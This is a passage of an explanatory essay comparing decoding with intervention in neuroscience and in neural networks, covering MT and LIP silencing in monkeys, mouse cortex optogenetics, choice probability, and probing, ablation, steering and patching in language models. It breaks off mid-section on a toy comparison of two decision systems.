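Both kinds of evidence exist for the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex that specialises in motion. *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* notes that damage around this area can leave people unable to see motion, and tests whether stimulating it makes people see motion that isn't there.

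Even in MT, animals do not use all the information that a decoder could find. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) stimulated 102 sites while three monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Neurons at every site were strongly tuned to direction, and at some sites they were also strongly tuned to depth. In two monkeys, stimulation biased choices mainly at sites with weak depth tuning and had little or no effect at sites with strong depth tuning. At one weakly tuned site, the effect was as large as making an extra 39% of the dots move in the neurons' preferred direction. When one of these monkeys later learned to judge depth, stimulation had a larger effect at the sites with strong depth tuning.

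Stimulating either kind of site shifted the third monkey's judgements of direction. This monkey also performed better, with a threshold of 16% of dots moving together, compared with about 22% for the other two. Two animals can therefore have the same information in the same area but differ in how much of it they use.

### Silencing the mouse cortex site by site

In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) compared decoding with silencing across the upper surface of the mouse cortex. The task was like the wheel-turning task behind the brain-wide map, except that patches could appear on both sides at once. The mouse had to bring the higher-contrast patch to the centre, or hold the wheel still if no patch appeared.

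The researchers first imaged the cortex and tried to decode three variables, holding the other two constant each time. Activity in the visual cortex on the side of the brain opposite the patch, and in a frontal area called the secondary motor cortex, predicted whether a patch was present. Activity across most of the imaged surface predicted whether the mouse was about to move, and the primary motor and somatosensory areas predicted this best. The researchers could not decode which way the mouse would turn. In separate recordings from single neurons, only about 2% of cells in the frontal area predicted the direction.

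They then silenced 52 sites, one at a time. The mice carried a gene that made inhibitory neurons respond to blue light, so a laser aimed at a site shut down the neurons around it. The laser stayed on from the appearance of the patches until the mouse responded. With equal patches on both sides, silencing the visual cortex biased choices by 35% away from the patch opposite the silenced site, and silencing the frontal area biased them by 22%. When the only patch was opposite the silenced site, the mice held the wheel still more often, as if they had not seen it. Across sites, the bias was proportional to how well a decoder could detect the patch there.

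Silencing the primary motor and somatosensory areas did not change how often the mice moved, even at nearly three times the laser power. Silencing the motor area reduced the wheel's peak speed by 21%, but silencing the somatosensory area had no such effect. A researcher who relied on decoding alone would have picked these areas as the most important for deciding whether to move. Their activity may instead reflect fine control of the paws, fidgeting, or a copy of a command issued elsewhere.

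Zatka-Haas and colleagues also built a model that predicts choices from activity in the visual cortex (V) and the frontal area (M) of the left and right hemispheres:

evidence for left = constant + v₁V_right + v₂V_left + m₁M_right + m₂M_left

The evidence for right has the same form with the sides swapped, and more evidence for a response makes it more likely. The researchers fitted the weights to the imaging sessions without using silencing data. The weight v₂ was negative and the other three were positive, so each side of the visual cortex promotes one choice and suppresses the other, while each side of the frontal area promotes both.

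A patch on the left activates the right hemisphere. In the model, silencing the right visual cortex then weakens the evidence for left and strengthens the evidence for right, which that area normally suppresses. Silencing the right frontal area weakens both. The model therefore predicts more failures to respond in both cases, but more turns in the wrong direction only when the visual cortex is silenced. The results of a further silencing experiment resembled these predictions. Because the researchers had fixed the weights beforehand, the resemblance is better evidence that the decision uses these signals than the match between decoding and bias alone.

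### Using brief pulses to test order

Silencing an area for a short time can show when the animal needs it. Zatka-Haas and colleagues gave 25 ms laser pulses at random moments within 300 ms of the patch's appearance:

| Area silenced | Pulses that lowered accuracy (ms from patch onset) |
|---|---|
| Visual cortex | −110 to +130 |
| Frontal area | +52 to +174 |
| Primary motor cortex | None |

It seems odd that silencing the visual cortex before there was anything to see should matter. But a pulse suppresses activity for more than 100 ms. Suppose a pulse at time t keeps an area quiet for a duration d, and the decision needs the area's activity between times a and b. The pulse then does harm if

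a − d < t < b

The end of this window, unlike its start, does not depend on how long the suppression lasts. The visual cortex had therefore made its contribution by about 130 ms and the frontal area by about 174 ms. The mice typically responded at 273 ms.

Timed silencing measures when the brain uses a signal, rather than when a decoder can first detect it. The measured end of each window still depends on a significance threshold, so a larger effect can be detected closer to the true end of its window. In the main experiment, silencing the visual cortex had a larger effect than silencing the frontal area, which should make the visual window appear to end later. The frontal window ended last, so differences in effect size probably don't explain the order. The researchers also smoothed accuracy over 100 ms, so the times are approximate.

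The pulses don't show that the frontal area gets its information from the visual cortex. The researchers acknowledge that the visual cortex may send information directly to the deeper structures that probably select the action. The frontal area could then be part of a slower parallel route.

### Choice signals that survive silencing

Neuroscientists often use choice probability to measure how strongly a neuron predicts a decision. They show an animal the same stimulus many times and sort the trials by the animal's choice. Because the stimulus doesn't change, it can't explain a difference in firing between the two choices. The choice probability is the probability that the neuron fires more on a random trial that ends in its preferred choice than on a random trial that ends in the other. This is the same ranking score as the AUC, so 0.5 is again chance level.

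A choice probability above 0.5 may mean that random variation in the neuron's firing influences the choice. But the decision could form elsewhere and affect the neuron through feedback, a possibility that *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* raises for two areas involved in judging self-motion. Or the neuron could share noise with other neurons that influence the choice. If a decision depended entirely on neuron x, and the activity of neuron y had a correlation of 0.4 with that of x, then y would also have a correlation of 0.4 with the signal that determines the choice, even if nothing used y's output.

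Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*) separated some of these possibilities by measuring choice signals before and after silencing nearby neurons. They recorded from MT while two monkeys judged motion, and from V4, a visual area that responds to form, while two others judged shapes. Muscimol stopped the local neurons from spiking and made the monkeys worse at their tasks.

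The researchers recorded the local field potential, the combined electrical signal from the tissue around an electrode. This signal reflects the input that neurons receive as well as their own firing, so it continues when they stop firing. The researchers calculated choice probability from its power in different frequency bands, using stimuli that gave equal performance before and after the drug:

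| Frequency band | Before silencing | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The high-gamma signal fell to chance, while the low-gamma signal did not change significantly. Neurons influence other areas by firing spikes, so a silenced site has no output that could affect the decision. Any choice signal that remains there must come from the site's input. Muscimol also reduced the power of the field potential by 76%, but the reduction was similar across frequencies, so it doesn't explain why only the high-gamma signal disappeared.

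Hou and colleagues interpret the high-gamma signal as information that the visual areas send forward to the decision. This is plausible, but high-gamma power closely follows local spiking, so it would probably lose its choice signal whether or not other areas used those spikes. The drop in performance is better evidence that the monkeys used these areas. The low-gamma signal may be feedback from a decision made elsewhere, or noise shared with other visual areas. Those areas may influence the decision, so the low-gamma signal could still come from a cause of the choice even if it is not local output.

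Before silencing, choice probability rose above chance at about 101 ms in the high-gamma band and 110 ms in the low-gamma band. This difference was not reliable, so timing could not have separated the two signals.

### A strong choice signal with little effect on choices

If choice probability measured an area's contribution to a decision, silencing the areas with the highest choice probabilities should impair decisions the most. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested this in MT and in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), the area at the centre of the dispute over ramps and jumps. Two monkeys watched about a second of motion, then reported its direction by looking at one of two targets.

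To measure the effect of silencing, the researchers fitted the monkeys' choices with a version of the softmax rule that allows for bias:

Pr(choose target) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

Here x is the strength of motion towards the target. The slope β measures sensitivity, and α measures bias towards one side. The two areas gave opposite results:

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
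| Loss of sensitivity after silencing | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing LIP didn't significantly change bias in the motion task either, although the researchers confirmed in every session that the drug had stopped the neurons from firing. Silencing LIP did affect behaviour in a separate task, where monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. It reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by about 9%.

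LIP's high choice probability may partly reflect when the researchers measured it. They counted MT spikes while the motion was on the screen, but LIP spikes over a 400 ms period that ended shortly before the eye movement. By then the monkey may already have decided, and LIP neurons could have been reflecting a finished decision or a planned eye movement. That would fit with the small effect of silencing LIP. Katz and colleagues suggest that the signal may come from feedback or extensive training, but acknowledge that other areas may do the same work in parallel.

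### When silencing has no effect

Silencing an area may have no effect because other areas carry the same information, or because the animal learns to do the task without that area. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. They also put both targets on the same side, so that LIP in the other hemisphere would be less able to take over, and still found no clear effect.

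In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP in four monkeys and got a different result. Two monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often. This bias then faded and had nearly vanished by trial 500. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

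The neurons stayed silent throughout, so the drug wearing off does not explain the recovery. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still avoided treats on the affected side. They had learned to compensate in the task they practised but had not recovered in general.

These results show that LIP can influence such decisions, but they don't fully contradict Katz and colleagues. The main effect was a bias, and changes in sensitivity were inconsistent between monkeys. LIP may help weigh one side against the other without being essential for judging the motion.

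Fetsch and colleagues found similar compensation in MT, an area that clearly matters for judging motion. They used light to suppress small clusters of neurons on a random half of trials. Early in a session, this shifted the monkeys' choices as much as making 3.5% of the dots move the other way would have. Later in the session, the shift was equivalent to only 0.7% of the dots, even though the light suppressed activity more strongly by then.

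Some compensation was much faster. In the first 500 trials of each session, the light shifted choices by 4.7% when the motion lasted less than about 350 ms, but by only 0.6% when it lasted longer. The monkeys could not know how long a trial would last, so their brains must have adjusted within a fraction of a second. The researchers suggest that later areas detected abnormal signals and relied more on other neurons. In an earlier experiment with one of the monkeys, the effects of electrical stimulation did not fade this way.

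The lack of an effect from silencing the mouse motor cortex is therefore inconclusive. Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced each site on only about 1.4% of trials, so the mice had little chance to adapt gradually. But other areas could have taken over within the trial, and the researchers note that ruling this out would require silencing several areas at once.

Opposite effects can also cancel out when averaged across trials. Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, analysed experiments in which mice switched between following the evidence and favouring one side. Silencing the cortex tended to increase side bias when the mice were following the evidence and reduce it when they were favouring a side. If silencing added 10 points of bias on half the trials and removed 10 on the other half,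 the average effect would be zero.

When silencing has an effect, the kind of effect can help identify the step involved. Silencing LIP mainly biases choices. By contrast, *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the superior colliculus slowed decisions, especially when motion was weak, as expected if the monkeys needed more evidence before they stopped deliberating. *Causal evidence for a domain-specific role of left superior frontal sulcus* reports that stimulating people's brains changed their criterion for making a choice in a perceptual task but not in a task about value. A claim about stages requires that one step can change while another stays the same, and such results help test this.

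### Estimating how much the brain relies on each area

Choice signals and silencing can lead to conflicting conclusions about an area's role even when both experiments are sound. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) developed a model that combines both kinds of data to estimate how heavily the brain weights each area (*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*).

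Monkeys judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. The ventral intraparietal area (VIP) and the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) both seemed relevant to this task. The activity of VIP neurons predicted the monkeys' choices much better than that of MSTd neurons. However, silencing VIP did not impair performance, while silencing MSTd did.

In the model, each area provides its own estimate of the direction of travel, and the brain combines the two:

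overall estimate = a_M × MSTd estimate + a_V × VIP estimate

The readout weights a_M and a_V add up to 1. If the two estimates have variances ε_M and ε_V, and their errors have covariance c, then

variance of overall estimate = a_M²ε_M + a_V²ε_V + 2a_M a_V c

A larger variance makes the animal less accurate. When one area is silent, the model gives the other a weight of 1.

The model also predicts how closely each neuron should follow the choice if the brain weights its signals as well as possible. This ideal correlation is the animal's threshold divided by the threshold one could achieve from that neuron alone. Dividing the observed correlation by the ideal one gives a multiplier for each area. If the errors in the two areas are independent,

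a_M / a_V = (MSTd multiplier / VIP multiplier) × (variance with MSTd silent / variance with VIP silent)

Suppose MSTd's estimate has a variance of 1 and VIP's has a variance of 3. Two very different ways of combining them can produce the same results when either area is completely silent:

| | Equal weights, independent errors | VIP almost ignored, shared errors (c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance with both areas active | 1 | 1 |
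| Variance with VIP silent | 1 | 1 |
| Variance with MSTd silent | 3 | 3 |
| MSTd multiplier | 0.5 | 1 |
| VIP multiplier | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance with VIP two-thirds silenced | 0.75 | 1 |

If the brain weights VIP and MSTd equally, it relies on VIP too much. Silencing VIP then removes both useful information and noise, and the two effects cancel. If the brain almost ignores VIP, silencing it changes nothing, and VIP neurons predict choices only because they share errors with MSTd. In both cases, VIP has a stronger choice signal than MSTd even though silencing VIP has no effect.

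The monkeys' data were compatible with both accounts, because nobody had measured how much noise the two areas share. When Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues assumed independent noise, they estimated that the ratio of MSTd's weight to VIP's was 0.8, while the best ratio would have been 2.8. When they assumed that noise in the areas' inputs limits how much information the areas carry, the estimated ratio was about 14 and the best ratio about 9. The multipliers don't settle the question, because calculating the ideal correlations also requires an assumption about noise.

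The researchers favour the account in which VIP has little weight. Under the alternative, the monkeys would have used less than 1% of the information in a population of 1,000 neurons, which seems unlikely in highly trained animals. They also argue that simple feedback from the decision can't explain VIP's choice signals, which were two to three times as strong as such feedback would produce.

The model includes only two areas and assumes that silencing one leaves activity in the other unchanged. It also predicts a larger loss after silencing MSTd than researchers observed, perhaps because the drug silenced only part of the area or because a third area contributes.

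Partial silencing would help decide between the two accounts. If the brain relies too much on VIP, silencing part of it should make the monkeys more accurate, as in the last row of the table. If the brain almost ignores VIP, accuracy should barely change. The researchers could also record from MSTd while VIP is silent. In the equal-weights example, MSTd's multiplier would double from 0.5 to 1, because the decision would then depend on MSTd alone. For the real data, the model predicts that choice correlations in MSTd would rise about 2.2-fold if the brain relies too much on VIP, and would stay roughly the same if it does not.

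## Testing use in neural networks by ablation, steering and patching

Artificial networks are easier to interfere with than brains. A researcher can precisely change the activations at one site and run the same input with and without the change. The weights normally stay fixed, so the network can't learn to do without the site over a few hundred trials, as the monkeys learned to do without LIP. These experiments can still wrongly suggest that a network uses the decoded information, or fail to detect that it does.

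### Three edits to an activation vector

Let h be the activations at one site, such as the residual stream at layer 20 for the last token of a prompt. Let v be a vector of length 1, such as a probe's weight vector after rescaling. The dot product h·v is the component of h along v. For patching, let s be the activations at the same site when the network processes a different input.

| Intervention | New activations | Question |
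|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | Does the output depend on what lies along v? |
| Steering | h + λv | Does the output change if the amount along v rises by λ? |
| Patching | h + (s·v − h·v)v | Does the output change towards the one for the other input? |

If h·v is 3 and s·v is 5, ablation sets h·v to 0, steering with λ = 1 raises it to 4, and patching sets it to 5. Researchers can also patch a whole site by replacing h with s.

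Ablation resembles silencing a brain area, and steering resembles electrical stimulation. Patching has no close equivalent in brains, because nobody can copy a monkey's neural activity from one trial into another. A positive result from any of these three methods suggests that later processing can respond to changes at the site. It does not suggest that the network has a value stage, since steering can also shift choices in System B.

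### Information that the task does not need

Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the heyday of probing, when researchers catalogued a wide range of information in model activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) asked whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

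They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network had learned from the same amount of data in mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors. In a similar experiment with random initial vectors, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

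In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use more directly by removing a property from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, ablated the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict each word from its final layer. Without any removal, BERT was 94% accurate, because the word was visible in the input.

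| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
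| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did no harm. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to decode, and removing them did the most harm. However, removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random did nearly as much. The 12-tag version of part of speech gives clearer evidence of use, because removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by about 4.

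Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe decoded a property and the effect of removing that property (p = 0.87). With only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant, so I put more weight on the individual comparisons.

The result for phrase boundaries also applies only to the final step, from the last layer to the predicted word. When the researchers hid the word and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, prediction worsened most for removals around layers 5 to 7. With the word hidden, part of speech was important around layer 3, although probes could decode it accurately only near the end of the network. The layer where a probe works best can therefore differ from the layer where prediction depends most on the information.

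### Use and decodability in different layers

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten black shapes in an image. A vision transformer divides the image into tiles and represents each with a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and the network computes its answer from that token.

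In one experiment, Huang and Chang used an image of a square and a rectangle and a second image of only the square. They copied the square's activations from the first image into the same place in the second. Doing this in the middle layers changed the network's count from 1 to 2. Because the patch replaced a square with a square, the square's token must have carried some information about the rest of the image. Linear probes could not read the count accurately from object tokens in these layers. In the final layers, their accuracy was over 90%, but patching the object tokens there no longer changed the network's answer.

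Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The result for the final-layer object tokens is easy to explain, because the answer comes from the CLS token and an object token can affect it only if later layers can pass its information to CLS. The result for CLS in the middle layers is more ambiguous. After the patch, the object tokens still come from the original image and may keep sending CLS information that overwrites the patched count, even if the network normally builds on the count already there.

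The middle-layer object tokens may also have been hard to decode for a less surprising reason, which is that the probes had to tell ten counts apart after training on about 750 images, whereas the patch only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. Each object token may carry a partial signal, such as whether there is another object in the image. This would fit a further test with three objects, where patching the rectangle's token into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang report that the general pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

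### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, some parts of it may matter much more than others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to decode whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly, with either "True" or "False".

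They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and fᵢ is how active it is on the current input. The researchers ranked the 16,384 features in this dictionary by how strongly the probe weights each one, w·dᵢ, where w is the probe's weight vector. They also ranked them by how much a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

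To ablate a set of features, they subtracted each one's contribution:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the chosen features

Ablating 54 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer on 27% of statements. For comparison, probe-only features (high on the probe's list but not on the model's) changed 6%, and random features changed 1%. The gap is smaller when every set has 16 features:

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
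|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's output, including activity | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Probe weight only | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Effect on the answer only | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features with the largest probe weights shifted the probe's output three times as much as the shared features but changed half as many answers. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference in answers changed was smaller, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

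The model does use what the probe found, since ablating the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers. The most effective set of 16 features was also chosen using only the probe and the activations, not the model's answers. It did better than the set chosen by the probe's weights alone because the selection also took into account how active each feature was, and a rarely active feature contributes little even if its weight is large.

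It is less clear that these features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction of the changes as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had originally answered "True" on 710 of the statements, and those answers could change only to "False". The ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Removing features that favour the word "True" could have the same effect, even if they do not reflect the model's judgement of the statements.

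### Could a small steering edit reveal use?

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared probing with steering in six Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It tested each model at eight checkpoints, which are copies that the developers saved during training and released. Linear probes could read the target variable with an AUC of at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint onwards.

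Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations at one site and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. The other five were outside that range, compared with about two expected by chance. In four of those five, steering towards the answer made the model less likely to give it.

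Early in training, the models may have made little use of the relevant information. At the first checkpoint, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers had an AUC of 0.524, barely better than guessing. By the end of training, the AUC was 0.909 for this model and 0.968 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Both must have been using the information somehow by then, yet steering still had no detectable effect.

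One possible reason is that the edits were too small. Xun reports effects for edits of length 1. At the end of training, the typical size of the largest model's activation along the probe direction was 2.16. If the two answers were at 2.16 and −2.16, they would be 4.32 apart, and an edit of length 1 would cover less than a quarter of that distance.

But the effects were also tiny. Xun measured them in logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The largest effect on the gap between the correct answer and its closest rival was 0.016. If this grew in proportion to the edit, an edit covering the full distance would add about 0.07, enough to raise a 50% chance to just under 52%. Xun also tried several strengths, which the paper doesn't list, and found no response at any of them. So the size of the edits probably isn't the whole explanation,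 unless the models respond only above some threshold.

I think the choice of direction is a bigger problem. In the earlier two-channel example, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, so the best decoder for s has weights of 1 and −1. When s rises naturally, only x₁ rises. Steering along the decoder's weights raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount. A later step that computes x₁ + x₂ will respond to s on every ordinary input but not to this edit. Steering along the activation pattern, which is (1, 0) here, would avoid the problem.

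The model may also hold the variable at other tokens or recompute it in later layers, and an edit at one site would leave those copies unchanged. Xun defends the simple edit as easy to compare across models and as a direct test of whether a direction that is good for reading the variable is also good for writing it. The results are good evidence against assuming that it is in these models, but much weaker evidence that the models don't use the variable.

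### When removal damages other information

Ablation can also suggest that a network uses a variable when it doesn't. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, using classifiers they had built not to use a particular concept. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "never". They trained it only on examples with the same value of this concept, so that it wouldn't learn to rely on negation.

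They then removed negation with the method used in amnesic probing. The classifier did not use negation, so its accuracy should not have changed. But if negation was correlated with the correct answer in the data used for removal, accuracy eventually fell to chance. A researcher relying on amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier had been using negation.

This happens because a probe trained on correlated data also picks up features of the main task. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can do so even if the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy, because adding the task's features can separate the two groups by a wider margin.

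Suppose an activation vector has two parts, t for the task and c for the concept, and a classifier answers "yes" whenever t is positive. The probe should use the direction (0, 1), but because of the correlation it learns (0.6, 0.8). For an input with t = 1 and c = 2, the amount along this direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Ablating it gives

(1 − 2.2 × 0.6, 2 − 2.2 × 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

The answer changes from "yes" to "no", although the classifier never looked at c.

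This kind of damage makes a positive result from amnesic probing less trustworthy, but it can't explain why removing phrase boundaries had no effect. The part-of-speech result is more open to doubt, because a word's part of speech is closely tied to the word itself. To check for collateral damage, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT's output layer the correct part of speech after removal and retrained that layer. Accuracy recovered to 97%, which is somewhat reassuring, but the retrained layer may have learned to work around other damage too.

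### Abnormal activations and backup components

Later layers learn to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce, and they may respond unpredictably to anything else. If an activation's component along a direction usually lies between 2 and 6, ablating it by setting it to zero gives later layers an unusual input. Replacing it with its average removes the information and disrupts later layers less.

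Steering can also produce abnormal activations. At the first checkpoint, the typical size of the largest Pythia model's activation along the probe direction was only 0.038, so an edit of length 1 was about 26 times larger. All four significant negative effects came from the first 2,000 training steps, so the models may have been reacting to the abnormal activations rather than to the variable.

In the truthfulness study, the size of the disturbance can't explain the results. Ablating the 16 features with the largest probe weights changed fewer answers than ablating the shared features, even though it removed more of the activation vector's length (13.9% on average, compared with 5.7%). The model also still answered "True" or "False" every time.

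Backup components cause the opposite error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that some components of language models are normally inactive and take over when another component is ablated. Suppose one component outputs x, a second supplies whatever the first leaves out, and the network adds the two:

output = first + (x − first)

Suppose one component of a network normally supplies x and a second supplies 0. If the second supplies x when the first is ablated, the output doesn't change, even though the network normally relies on the first for x. A researcher could detect this compensation by ablating both components, or by holding the second at its normal output while ablating the first.

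Later layers can also rebuild information that a researcher has removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Their method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so later layers could use whatever was left.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

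Patching uses values from real inputs, which might seem to protect it from these problems. But patching along a single direction can combine real values in a way that never occurs naturally. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x  
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activations from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

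The patch copies part of the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit into the dormant one, which never varies in normal operation. As a result, the patch works perfectly, as if the direction carried x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the correct completion is "Mary". They searched the hidden units in layer 8 for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first:

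| What they patched | Reduction in the model's preference for the correct name (%) |
|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 |
| All the hidden units in that layer | −8 |

The layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden activity can't affect anything later in the network. Most of the patch's effect depended on the part of its direction that lies in these disconnected dimensions. Replacing all the hidden units, which also replaces whatever lies along the direction, slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. By contrast, patching along a direction found in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after the disconnected part of that direction was removed.

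Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject a genuine direction. Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal in the three-unit network. But when they removed the disconnected part of the h₃ direction and repeated the patch, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

This figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, gives an output of 5, but rescaling also gives 5 for the dormant route. The toy network has only one output, so every direction that can affect that output passes the rescaled test, and the test can't distinguish the two routes. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

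Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the hidden-unit direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, patching changed the answer as intended about 4% of the time for the hidden units and 70% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that contributes consistently is important even if it can't change the answer by itself.

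The two groups therefore largely agree about where GPT-2 carries the order of the names. They disagree about whether a patch that works through a dormant pathway is an illusion or a discovery about the network's geometry. A claim about computational stages requires that the network use the variable on ordinary inputs, so a pathway that only a patch can activate doesn't support one.

### Controls for a sound test

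Interventions need to be compared with similar edits that should have no specific effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, provide a good example. They tested whether models trained on both images and text use visual representations when they reason about text alone. For each model, they took the direction from the average image activation to the average text activation and ablated it with an adjustable dose α:

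h′ = h − α(h·v)v

In Chameleon-7B, ablating this direction at one layer reduced accuracy on a written navigation task by 27.6 points and increased accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy fell on only one of the two tasks. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect.

Ablating random directions is a weak control on its own, because it often removes less of the activation than ablating the real direction does. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested directions matched for the amount they removed. The gap between the two tasks was 15.2 points for the real direction and averaged −1.9 points for the matched ones. In the models where they had to tune the dose, they chose it again using half of the examples and confirmed the effect on the other half.

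Researchers who search for a direction should also test it on data they did not use to find it. Wu and colleagues criticise another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, in which a direction was found for a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Such a search, across thousands of dimensions, may find a direction that changes one answer but represents nothing general.

Researchers can check that removal is selective by applying it to a network known not to use the variable, as Kumar and colleagues recommend. They can check that a patch along one direction reflects normal processing by comparing it with a patch of the whole site. They should also report how far each edit moves the activations relative to the natural variation between inputs.

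A negative result needs a control showing that the experiment could have worked. In the Pythia models, for example, a researcher could patch the whole activation vector at the site where steering failed. If that changed the answer, the site would affect the answer and the probe's direction would probably be the problem. If it didn't, the model might be using the variable elsewhere or restoring it later, and the next step would be to patch several tokens or layers at once.

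## Testing whether one variable is computed from another

Steering can shift choices even in System B, which compares options attribute by attribute, so telling whether a system computes the values of its options requires other tests.

Suppose a researcher trains a decoder for V₁ on the inputs to either system, where amounts and probabilities are still separate. The decoder's direction has weight w₁ on a₁ and w₂ on p₁. Steering by c along this direction adds cw₁ to a₁ and cw₂ to p₁, so the margin in favour of option 1 rises by

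w₁ × cw₁ + w₂ × cw₂ = c(w₁² + w₂²)

The rise is the same in both systems, although only A computes V₁.

### Damaging the middle layer

The systems differ in how they respond to damage in the middle layer, where A holds the two values and B holds the two differences. Let both weights be 1, and let amounts and probabilities run from 0 to 10 with an average of 5. The average value is then 10 and the average difference is 0. The researcher fixes one unit in each system at its average, V₁ in A and the amount difference in B. The table gives the margin in favour of option 1, with each option written as (amount, probability):

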